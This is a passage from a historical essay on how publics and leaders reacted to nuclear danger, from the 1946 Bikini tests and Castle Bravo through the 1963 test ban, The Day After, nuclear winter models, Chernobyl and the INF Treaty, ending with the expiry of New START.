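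Reporters covered the second explosion more carefully than the first, but news of the radiation took longer to reach the public because the radiation was invisible and much of the information about it was secret. In Time's *Atomic Age Lesson*, Warren warned that two bombs in the water beside the Statue of Liberty could turn Manhattan into "a ghost town for 50 to 100 years." David Bradley, who had monitored radiation at Bikini, described the contamination in *No Place to Hide* (1948), which sold about 250,000 copies by the end of 1949.

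The Joint Chiefs of Staff's Evaluation Board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote soon after the second test that the ships had become "radioactive stoves" that would have killed everyone aboard. In its final report, in 1947, the board warned that atomic bombs, especially together with germ weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface." That warning is closer to a modern idea of existential risk than most of what officials had said in 1945.

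The board's members had studied the two bombs' effects in detail and took the danger extremely seriously. They accepted that a peace based on international agreement would be best, but their main practical advice was that the United States should keep its dominance in atomic weapons until such a peace was possible. They hoped that universal fear of the bomb would deter war. They also wanted Congress to define when a president could strike first at a country preparing an atomic attack, and thought that even making bomb material might justify war. Senior officials found this too controversial to publish, and the report remained secret until 1975.

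### The surveys of June and August 1946

William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air. In August 1946 he wrote that awe of the bomb had largely disappeared since the Bikini tests. He thought ordinary people had lived with a nightmare for nearly a year and were glad of any excuse to feel relieved.

A Social Science Research Council committee under the sociologist Leonard Cottrell arranged national surveys of public opinion on the atomic bomb for June and August 1946, before and after the Bikini tests. One part used ordinary polling, and the other used "intensive" interviews, in which people explained their answers in their own words. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports both parts in 310 pages. Eberhart (1947) summarized the intensive interviews for the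 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

By August, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not at all worried about it, and many others said they were hardly worried. Only a quarter admitted to being worried. A third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. The rest, when asked, overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb.

Many people were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships, but Eberhart found that the tests had not changed the general belief that the weapon was in a class of its own. Only about 1 percent said that people exaggerated the danger. This is evidence against Laurence's account, although Eberhart gives a single figure for worry rather than separate ones for June and August, so some people may have felt relieved. There is also little sign that Americans had lived in constant fear of the bomb before the tests. In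 a Gallup poll of October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, 2 percent named controlling the atomic bomb as the most important problem facing the country in the next year, while 42 percent named jobs. The question favored immediate problems, but people in constant fear would probably have mentioned the bomb more often.

### How people could accept the danger and not worry

Of the people who were not worried about the bomb, only one in seven said it was because there was no threat. They believed, for example, that nobody else could make a bomb or that the country would find a defense. Most accepted the danger and gave reasons that would apply to any distant problem. They said they were busy, they could do nothing about it, or it was the government's job. One man compared himself to someone living in earthquake country, who gains nothing by going to bed worried every night.

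People were fairly realistic about how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. Only 2 percent thought that other countries could never make one, and 5 percent thought that it would take them ten years or "a long time." General Groves, who had far more information, was predicting twenty years. But many of those who expected other countries to have the bomb soon still reasoned as if the monopoly would last. They said that the bomb made peace easier to keep because other countries feared it and would not provoke the United States.

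Faith in American science was another source of comfort. About a quarter of the people interviewed thought there was no defense against the bomb, but well over a third expected the United States to develop a defense before any other country had the weapon. They argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defense. Others found reassurance in the bomb's power. They thought it was so terrible that no government would dare to start a war in which others might use it.

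The opposition to control by the United Nations is harder to interpret, because most opponents understood the proposal to mean giving away the secret of the bomb. Neither the Acheson-Lilienthal plan nor Baruch's would simply have done that, so the answers are little guide to what people would have thought of the real proposals. They do show why a politician could not count on public support. Even people who liked the United Nations and thought it should settle disputes involving the United States did not want to trust it with the bomb, and many of them distrusted the Soviet Union.

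Eberhart concluded that repeating the facts would not necessarily make people more concerned, because they could accept a fact without letting it affect the rest of their thinking. But she was sure that a threatening incident involving the bomb would cause a strong public reaction.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of the Bravo device expected an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had misjudged how one ingredient, lithium-7, would behave. The explosion was about 650 times as powerful as that of either Crossroads bomb. It dug up coral and turned it into radioactive ash, which the wind carried east over inhabited islands. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the fallout covered some 7,000 square miles.

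On Rongelap, about 100 miles away, the ash fell like snow and children played in it. People there and on nearby Ailinginae were soon vomiting, and later suffered burns and lost their hair. The Americans took about two days to evacuate them, and let the islanders go home in 1957. Many who had been children in 1954 later developed thyroid tumors. The people of Rongelap left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the island was safe.

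The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles from the explosion and outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed his death on hepatitis from blood transfusions.

At first the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, called the explosion a "routine atomic test." *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how the news came out anyway. A marine corporal on Kwajalein, 176 miles from Bikini, wrote to his mother about the flash, and Japanese newspapers broke the story after the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port in the middle of March. President Eisenhower then said the explosion must have "surprised and astonished" the scientists. By April 4, reports and rumors had set off a "wave of fear"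 around the world, according to The New York Times' *The H-Bomb* (1954). No full official account of the fallout appeared until the following February, when the commission published *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955).

### Leaders and scientists after Bravo

On April 2, 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests while the powers continued to discuss disarmament. He was responding directly to the Bravo test and the harm to the fishermen. India had no nuclear weapons to test, so it gave up nothing by making the proposal.

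Winston Churchill, prime minister again, was already alarmed. He had read a speech by an American congressman, Sterling Cole, about the first hydrogen explosion, in 1952. On March 9, before news of Bravo's fallout came out, he wrote to Eisenhower that a few of the new bombs could kill several million people in London. A description in words had evidently been enough to frighten him. He pressed for a meeting with the Soviet leaders, but in July his cabinet also approved a British hydrogen bomb. He told the House of Commons in March 1955 that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror." Churchill took the danger more seriously than he had in 1945, and again looked for protection in having the bomb and deterring attack.

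The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said on March 12, 1954, that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. The timing again makes Bravo an unlikely cause, because the *Lucky Dragon* had not yet reached port. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb the previous August. Later in March, according to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet weapons scientists drafted an article warning that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable. The leadership did not publish it. Malenkov apparently believed in something close to existential risk, but it was politically dangerous for him to say so. His rivals objected that his remark would weaken the will to resist capitalism, and he soon retreated to the usual position that a war would destroy only the capitalist system. They used the remark against him when he lost the premiership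 in February 1955.

Eisenhower disliked the damage that testing was doing to the United States' reputation abroad, and that spring he asked his advisers whether the country should accept a pause. They advised against it in June, arguing that a pause would be hard to police and that the United States might lose its lead. He did not change American policy for another four years.

Bravo had a clearer effect on a group of scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, studied Japanese data on the ash and worked out that much of the explosion's energy, and most of its fallout, had come from an outer layer of ordinary uranium. He shared his conclusions with Bertrand Russell. In July 1955 Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he had signed with ten scientists, including Rotblat and Albert Einstein, who had died that April.

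The manifesto's signatories distinguished the loss of cities from the loss of humanity. They wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. But they now knew, "especially since the Bikini test," that bombs could spread destruction much more widely, and they feared that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, which is an existential risk in the modern sense. They based this fear on the visible effects of one accident and a forecast of what many bombs would do.

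The Russell-Einstein Manifesto also argued that banning nuclear weapons would not be enough, since both sides would start making them again once a war began, and called on governments to renounce war itself. In the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, Russell had wanted to threaten it with war, so he had completely changed his mind about the remedy. By 1955 the Soviet Union could retaliate, which would have been a good reason to drop the idea even without the Bravo test. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward.

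### Fallout in daily life

In Japan, inspectors soon found tuna contaminated by fallout in the markets, and customers stopped buying fish. Residents of Tokyo's Suginami ward started a petition against hydrogen bombs, which grew into a national campaign with more than 30 million signatures by August 1955.

Americans reacted more slowly. In the summer of 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a poll of 6,500 people. The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War* reported that only 8 percent were "worried most" about war and other world problems. Bravo was the kind of incident Eberhart had in mind, but within a few months most Americans were again worrying mainly about other things.

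The fear grew as evidence of contamination appeared in the United States. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959, strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, had begun to appear in American wheat and milk. It falls on pasture, and cows eat it with the grass. Because strontium behaves like calcium in the body, children who drink the milk store some of it in their growing bones. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth in 1958 to measure how much strontium they contained.

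The new fears supported a campaign against testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, ran an advertisement in which the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looked anxiously at a little girl. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt in testing. The film *On the Beach* (1959), in which fallout from a nuclear war slowly kills the last survivors in Australia, also contributed. American officials feared that its emotional appeal would lead audiences to think about "radical solutions" instead of disarmament with practical safeguards.

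Many of the people Eberhart described had said that the bomb was remote and did not affect them. Strontium in milk made the bomb part of family life, and parents could worry about the milk without thinking much about foreign policy. This may explain why fallout, which few people could connect to a particular death, mobilized more Americans than pictures of Hiroshima had. But people who feared contaminated milk wanted the tests to stop and might not object to the weapons themselves. Support for a test ban also fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse, according to Boyer. Americans weighed the risk from fallout against the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union.

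### The moratorium and the problem of verification

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 and began negotiating a treaty in Geneva. The hardest problem was how to detect cheating. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from explosions in the air, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders regarded such inspections as spying, as they had in 1946.

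In April 1959, Eisenhower suggested that if the powers could not agree on inspection, they could ban tests in the atmosphere and leave underground ones for later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded a bomb with the force of about 50 million tons of TNT, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

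The new American tests took place partly at Christmas Island in the Pacific. The government had invited the world to watch Crossroads in 1946, but the Kennedy administration allowed no eyewitness reports or photographs of mushroom clouds. According to Time's *The Atom*, officials admitted that they imposed these restrictions more for psychological reasons than for security, since Soviet instruments could detect the explosions anyway. The government now assumed that pictures of a test would turn people against the United States.

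In August 1962 the Americans and British offered two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required inspections in the Soviet Union. The other would have banned all tests except those underground and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

### The Cuban missile crisis

That October, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and prepared to invade. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

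The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war between one in three and even. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew less than they thought. American planners did not realize that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. On October 27, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

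The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a useful test of the claim that leaders must see destruction before they support international control, because the feared destruction did not happen. Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more interested in agreement afterward. In his letter of October 28 accepting Khrushchev's terms, Kennedy wrote that the two countries should give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. The crisis is only a partial test, though, because Hiroshima and years of much larger tests had already shown both leaders what nuclear weapons could do.

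### Why the treaty came in 1963

Negotiators went back to arguing about inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States came down to seven. In a conciliatory speech on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. On July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

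Concern about fallout cannot explain the timing by itself, since it was already strong in 1959 and August 1962, when the Soviet Union rejected similar offers. By the summer of 1963, the missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and each side had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and had less need of more. Khrushchev was also quarreling openly with China, whose leaders had mocked his retreat from Cuba, so an agreement with Washington suited him better than before. The crisis probably made both governments more willing to compromise, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections, which they avoided by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

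Concern about fallout helps explain which tests the treaty banned, but so does concern about verification, because the explosions that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect from abroad. Governments that cared only about fallout would have had little reason to ban underground tests, and concern about verification alone could have led to the same ban. The treaty's text is therefore not enough to determine which concern mattered more.

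Kennedy's own reasons were mixed. In a television address on July 26 he spoke of reducing tension, of children with leukemia and of slowing the arms race. He also feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and had said in March that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. During the talks, he asked his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China and France refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

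The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States continued a vigorous program of underground tests and stayed ready to resume atmospheric ones. The treaty had no inspectors and created no international authority, and a state could withdraw on three months' notice. Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, it banned a practice that alarmed the public but let governments keep the weapons.

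### Underground tests and public indifference

According to Boyer, the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban than in the five years before, and some of the later tests used bombs about 50 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty possibly "an ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster." The world's nuclear arsenals grew from more than 30,000 warheads in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986.

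Public concern about nuclear war fell while the arsenals grew. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. In 1965 only 16 percent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came to its convention. By 1973 a sociologist who studied student attitudes could call the atom bomb "a dead issue."

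The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton blamed the loss of concern on "psychic numbing," a deadening of feeling that he had first described in survivors of Hiroshima. He argued that people who could not bear the thought of annihilation had to suppress what they knew to live normally. Boyer found this suggestive but thought it could not explain why concern had risen in the 1950s and then collapsed, since the threat of annihilation was there throughout.

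He gave more weight to changes in those years. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and further treaties gave an impression of progress. Nuclear strategy became too technical for most outsiders to follow, while officials promoted nuclear power as the beginning of a golden age. Above all, the bomb was out of sight, so newspapers no longer had mushroom clouds to print, and novelists and filmmakers lost interest. The Vietnam War also gave peace activists a more immediate cause.

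Some of this calm was reasonable, since the chance of war probably fell after 1962. But a war would have become more destructive as the arsenals grew, and people's concern did not grow to match. The treaty also ended most of the fallout, which had reminded people how destructive a war would be.

In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students *Hiroshima/Nagasaki*, a documentary with graphic scenes of the victims' suffering. The students were more opposed to nuclear war when tested immediately afterwards. Boyer doubted that the effect would last, and compared it to the way drivers slow down after passing an accident and speed up again a few miles later.

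## A film, a climate model and Chernobyl, 1983–1987

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans, a far larger audience than the students who saw *Hiroshima/Nagasaki* in 1970, watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and fallout slowly kills people in nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told newspaper readers that smoke from such a war might darken and freeze the earth. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and in December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of their nuclear missiles. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war for 42 years. If the film, the forecast or the accident helped bring about the treaty, governments can move toward control without seeing another city destroyed.

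### The Day After

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) traces the film to Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive who had the idea after seeing a thriller about a nuclear power plant accident. At the time, some Reagan administration officials were telling Americans that they could survive a nuclear war. Thomas Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that with enough shovels to dig shelters, "everyone is going to make it." The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar. The film-makers turned down the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

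Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both sides would stop building more nuclear weapons, thought the film would win them recruits. They obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and staffed telephone lines. Conservatives denounced the film before they had seen it, and psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. The controversy helped attract tens of millions more viewers than ABC had expected, and 62 percent of the households watching television that night watched the film.

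David Craig, a television producer and professor, later wrote a book whose subtitle claims that the film "Helped End the Cold War" (GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023)). For that to be true, the film must have changed either what the public wanted or what Reagan did. Both can be examined, because researchers studied the public closely and Reagan kept a diary.

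### Viewers before and after the broadcast

The film most clearly affected mood and attention. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast. People thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, and many viewers said the film had frightened or depressed them. They became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Less-educated viewers reported the largest increases in worry. But people who had not watched also thought more about nuclear war, so the weeks of publicity probably caused much of the effect. The effect faded within several weeks.

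The panic that some psychiatrists had expected did not happen, and most of the hotlines for distressed viewers stayed quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a survey of parents the night after the broadcast. Few reported that their children had been very upset, and older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference because younger children react mainly to what they see, while older ones can grasp what it means. The idea of nuclear war apparently frightened children more than the pictures did.

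Studies disagree about whether the film changed perceived risk. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams and colleagues, 1984) found no change in how likely or how severe people thought a nuclear war would be. It was based on interviews across the country on the night of the broadcast, with 510 people before the film and 418 after it. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. It reported that the film and the controversy around it did change people's estimates of the probability of war.

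Interviewing the same people twice is the more sensitive method because it measures changes within each person, but it also leaves more time for other news to affect the answers. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva on November 23, three days after the broadcast, and anyone interviewed after that had a new reason to expect war. The survey by Adams and colleagues avoided this problem by finishing in one evening, but it could detect only an immediate reaction.

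Fiske cites more than a dozen studies, using national, local and classroom samples, and none found an effect on what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons. She reports the same result for the students who saw *Hiroshima/Nagasaki* in 1970. In the survey by Adams and colleagues, the shares of people for and against a mutual freeze did not change. With samples of that size, the survey could have missed a shift smaller than about five or six percentage points, but a film that transformed opinion would have produced a larger one.

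Reagan may even have gained support. Adams and colleagues asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under him or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president. The share who declined to name either man rose from 47 to 58 percent. *Before and the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, may have contributed to it by arguing on ABC straight after the film that it supported the administration's policy.

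The film's lack of effect on policy views is not very surprising, because by Fiske's figures 77 percent of Americans already favored a mutual freeze, and the film proposed no policy. It is harder to explain why so few supporters of the freeze acted on their view. Fiske found that antinuclear activists often thought about nuclear war and believed that citizens could prevent it but that nobody could survive it. The film encouraged the belief that nobody could survive a nuclear war but gave viewers no reason to think they could prevent one. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to influence events after the broadcast, although more of them intended to take some antinuclear action.

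Fear of nuclear war had also been falling before the film was shown. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. That June, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. They were responding to worsening relations with Moscow and to talk of surviving a nuclear war, although there had been no new visible destruction.

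### Reagan's diary

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10, 1983. He called it "very effective" in that day's *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed." He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. Two days before the broadcast, he wrote that the film was antinuclear propaganda but that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. The first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast, as planned.

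In his entry for November 18, he also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended an attack, and he discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. The same day, he received a briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called a "most sobering experience." In his memoirs he wrote that the briefing resembled the film and that he thought people who considered nuclear war winnable were crazy.

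Reagan had reached that view before he saw the film. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." According to his adviser Martin Anderson, Reagan visited the air defense headquarters in Colorado in 1979 and learned that the United States could not stop even one incoming missile. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defenses. The film evidently upset him, but his diary suggests that it confirmed his opinions rather than changed them.

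### How smoke could cool the earth

Sagan's forecast came partly from observations of Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived in 1971, dust covered the whole planet. The dust warmed the upper atmosphere and cooled the ground by blocking sunlight. Sagan and several colleagues wondered whether dust from nuclear explosions could do the same on Earth. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed to a more important source of fine particles, the smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields. They estimated that for weeks this smoke might reduce noon sunlight by a factor of two to more than a hundred.

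According to the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would send up black soot. Soot absorbs sunlight, so it warms the air around it and rises further. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds, rain cannot wash it out, and it can spread around the world and stay there for years. With enough soot overhead, the ground would get less light and cool, growing seasons would shorten and harvests would fail, so people far from any explosion could starve.

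The effect is very sensitive to the amount of soot. Direct sunlight falls exponentially as the soot gets thicker. If one layer of soot lets through half the light, five such layers let through

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percent. With half as much soot, the figure is

0.5²·⁵ ≈ 0.18,

which is six times as much light. This leaves out scattered light, but it shows why an error in estimating how much of a city would burn can turn a very dark sky into a hazy one.

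In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, modeled the effects of a 5,000-megaton nuclear war. They predicted that sunlight would fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures would drop to −25°C. In their model, even a much smaller attack on cities caused severe cooling, which implied that a country that struck first might destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back.

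Before the scientific journal published the work, Sagan hired a public relations firm and held a conference with a satellite link to Soviet scientists. He also wrote an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, asking readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out that letter-writing was a small remedy for such a danger. She draws on a study of American high school seniors in which those concerned about nuclear war tended to be interested in politics, while those who despaired tended to withdraw from it. A forecast that left no way to survive could easily have produced despair, though Powell finds that more immediate troubles such as unemployment strongly influenced how Americans responded.

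### Revisions and recent models

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without oceans to supply heat or winds to carry it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C in the northern mid-latitudes. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability." Cooling on that scale would still have ruined many harvests, but newspapers began to write about a "nuclear autumn" instead of a nuclear winter.

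The forecasts later became more alarming again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that 150 million tons of soot would cool the earth by 7 to 8°C and keep it cold for years, much longer than in the models of the 1980s. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues included the effects on crops, livestock and fisheries. They estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly of hunger, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. In 2025 a team led by Yuning Shi at Pennsylvania State University estimated that world corn production could fall by about 80 percent after a global war.

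These results depend on how much soot the fires would lift into the stratosphere, which no experiment can settle. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos simulated the burning of one city area and concluded that most of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would stay too low to cause lasting cooling. Robock's group replied that the simulation had too little fuel to represent a dense city. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at almost every step, beginning with which targets would burn. The crop models may accurately predict the effects of a given amount of soot, but they are little help in estimating how much soot a war would produce.

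Both leaders knew of the nuclear winter theory. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that a volcano had once caused snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. A month later, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter made deterrence and missile defense more important. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader that March, said in an interview in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us." He was recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and he was praising himself and his colleagues for acting on the warning. His account is still evidence that a forecast alone can matter to a head of government, but it doesn't show which decision the forecast changed.

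### Chernobyl

Reactor number 4 at Chernobyl exploded and burned on April 26, 1986, during a badly managed safety test. Two workers died that night. Another 28 people, mostly firefighters and plant staff, died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and experts still disagree about how many cancer deaths the accident will cause in total. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until April 28, after staff at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

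Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television on May 14. The speech was partly a defense against foreign criticism, but he also said the accident had shown once more what an abyss would open if nuclear war befell mankind. The Soviet Union had halted nuclear tests in August 1985, before the accident, and he extended the halt until August 6, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He offered to meet Reagan in a European capital or in Hiroshima to agree on a test ban. This was the proposal he tied most closely to Chernobyl, but the United States did not join the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

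In private, the accident seems to have affected Gorbachev in two ways. At a Politburo meeting on July 3, he attacked the managers of the nuclear industry for having assured the leadership for thirty years that everything was safe. His complaint concerned secrecy and incompetence more than war. But he also wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else," because he could now imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, recalled that the nuclear danger had stopped being abstract for Soviet people. Both men already knew the official estimates of what a nuclear war would do. If their recollections are accurate, they learned something from dealing with one burning reactor that they had not learned from those estimates.

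Governments agreed on two conventions unusually quickly. Experts drafted them in Vienna that summer, and a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion. One requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross its borders. The other sets out how states can request and provide help. Chernobyl clearly caused these agreements, since earlier guidelines on the same subjects had been voluntary. But neither convention gave inspectors any power over reactors, and notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons remained voluntary. As after COVID-19, governments quickly adopted measures for coping with the next disaster, but their measures for preventing one were much weaker.

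### Why the missile treaty came in 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range arsenals and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defense to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on medium-range missiles depend on limits to missile defense. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

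The American side had proposed something very similar in November 1981, when Reagan offered to cancel the planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the medium-range missiles it had already deployed. This was two years before *The Day After* and the nuclear winter theory, so they cannot explain the offer. Large protests in Western Europe were one reason for it, although several of Reagan's officials liked the proposal partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. The protesters feared a war that had not happened, so forecast harm did influence the treaty, but through a proposal that was partly propaganda.

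A war scare may have made Reagan more willing to talk. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Overpeck repeats the common account that the Soviet military nearly mistook the exercise for a real attack. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger." But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the Soviet leadership had never believed an attack was coming.

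In a diary entry a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote about Soviet paranoia but didn't mention the exercise, and the most alarming intelligence reached Washington later. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), attributes the change to the events of that autumn, including the film, the briefing and Able Archer. Jack Matlock, the adviser who helped write the speech, said Reagan had always planned to negotiate once the United States had rearmed. Reagan's statements from 1981 and 1982 support Matlock's account of the president's aims, but the events of 1983 may have made Reagan more anxious to pursue them soon.

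None of this explains why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had rejected in 1981. In a statement in January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 and accepted inspections on Soviet soil. He wanted to spend less on the military and more on the stagnant economy, and the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by more than half early that year. Before Reykjavik, he warned his advisers that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. The INF Treaty itself saved little money, since it covered only about 4 percent of the two countries' warheads, but it was a first step toward ending the larger competition.

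Chernobyl probably helped by making Gorbachev more impatient and by discrediting the secrecy that Soviet officials had always insisted on. The INF Treaty let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, which Stalin and Khrushchev would have regarded as licensed spying. But the order of events suggests that the accident was only a contributing cause. A Soviet leader with Gorbachev's aims would have had good reasons to sign the treaty even if the accident had never happened, and it is hard to imagine the accident persuading Andropov to sign it.

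The episode still counts against the strong claim about visible destruction. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev seriously discussed giving up weapons that no one had used in their political lifetimes, and Reagan had reached that position mainly by thinking about a war that had not happened. However, both men had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and Gorbachev had grown up in a region that the Germans occupied. They also planned to carry out the reductions themselves and inspect each other's, without the international ownership that Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted.

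### The end of the treaties

More agreements followed, and the world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. The end of the Cold War made most of these cuts possible, but the treaty limits did not last. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

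Leaders still said that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russian troops entered Ukraine seven weeks later. As in 1946, the governments disagreed much more about whether they could trust one another than about what the weapons would do. Fading memories of the 1980s may have made it politically easier to leave the treaties, but Russia's violation and China's growing arsenal are enough to explain why Washington lost interest in keeping the old limits.

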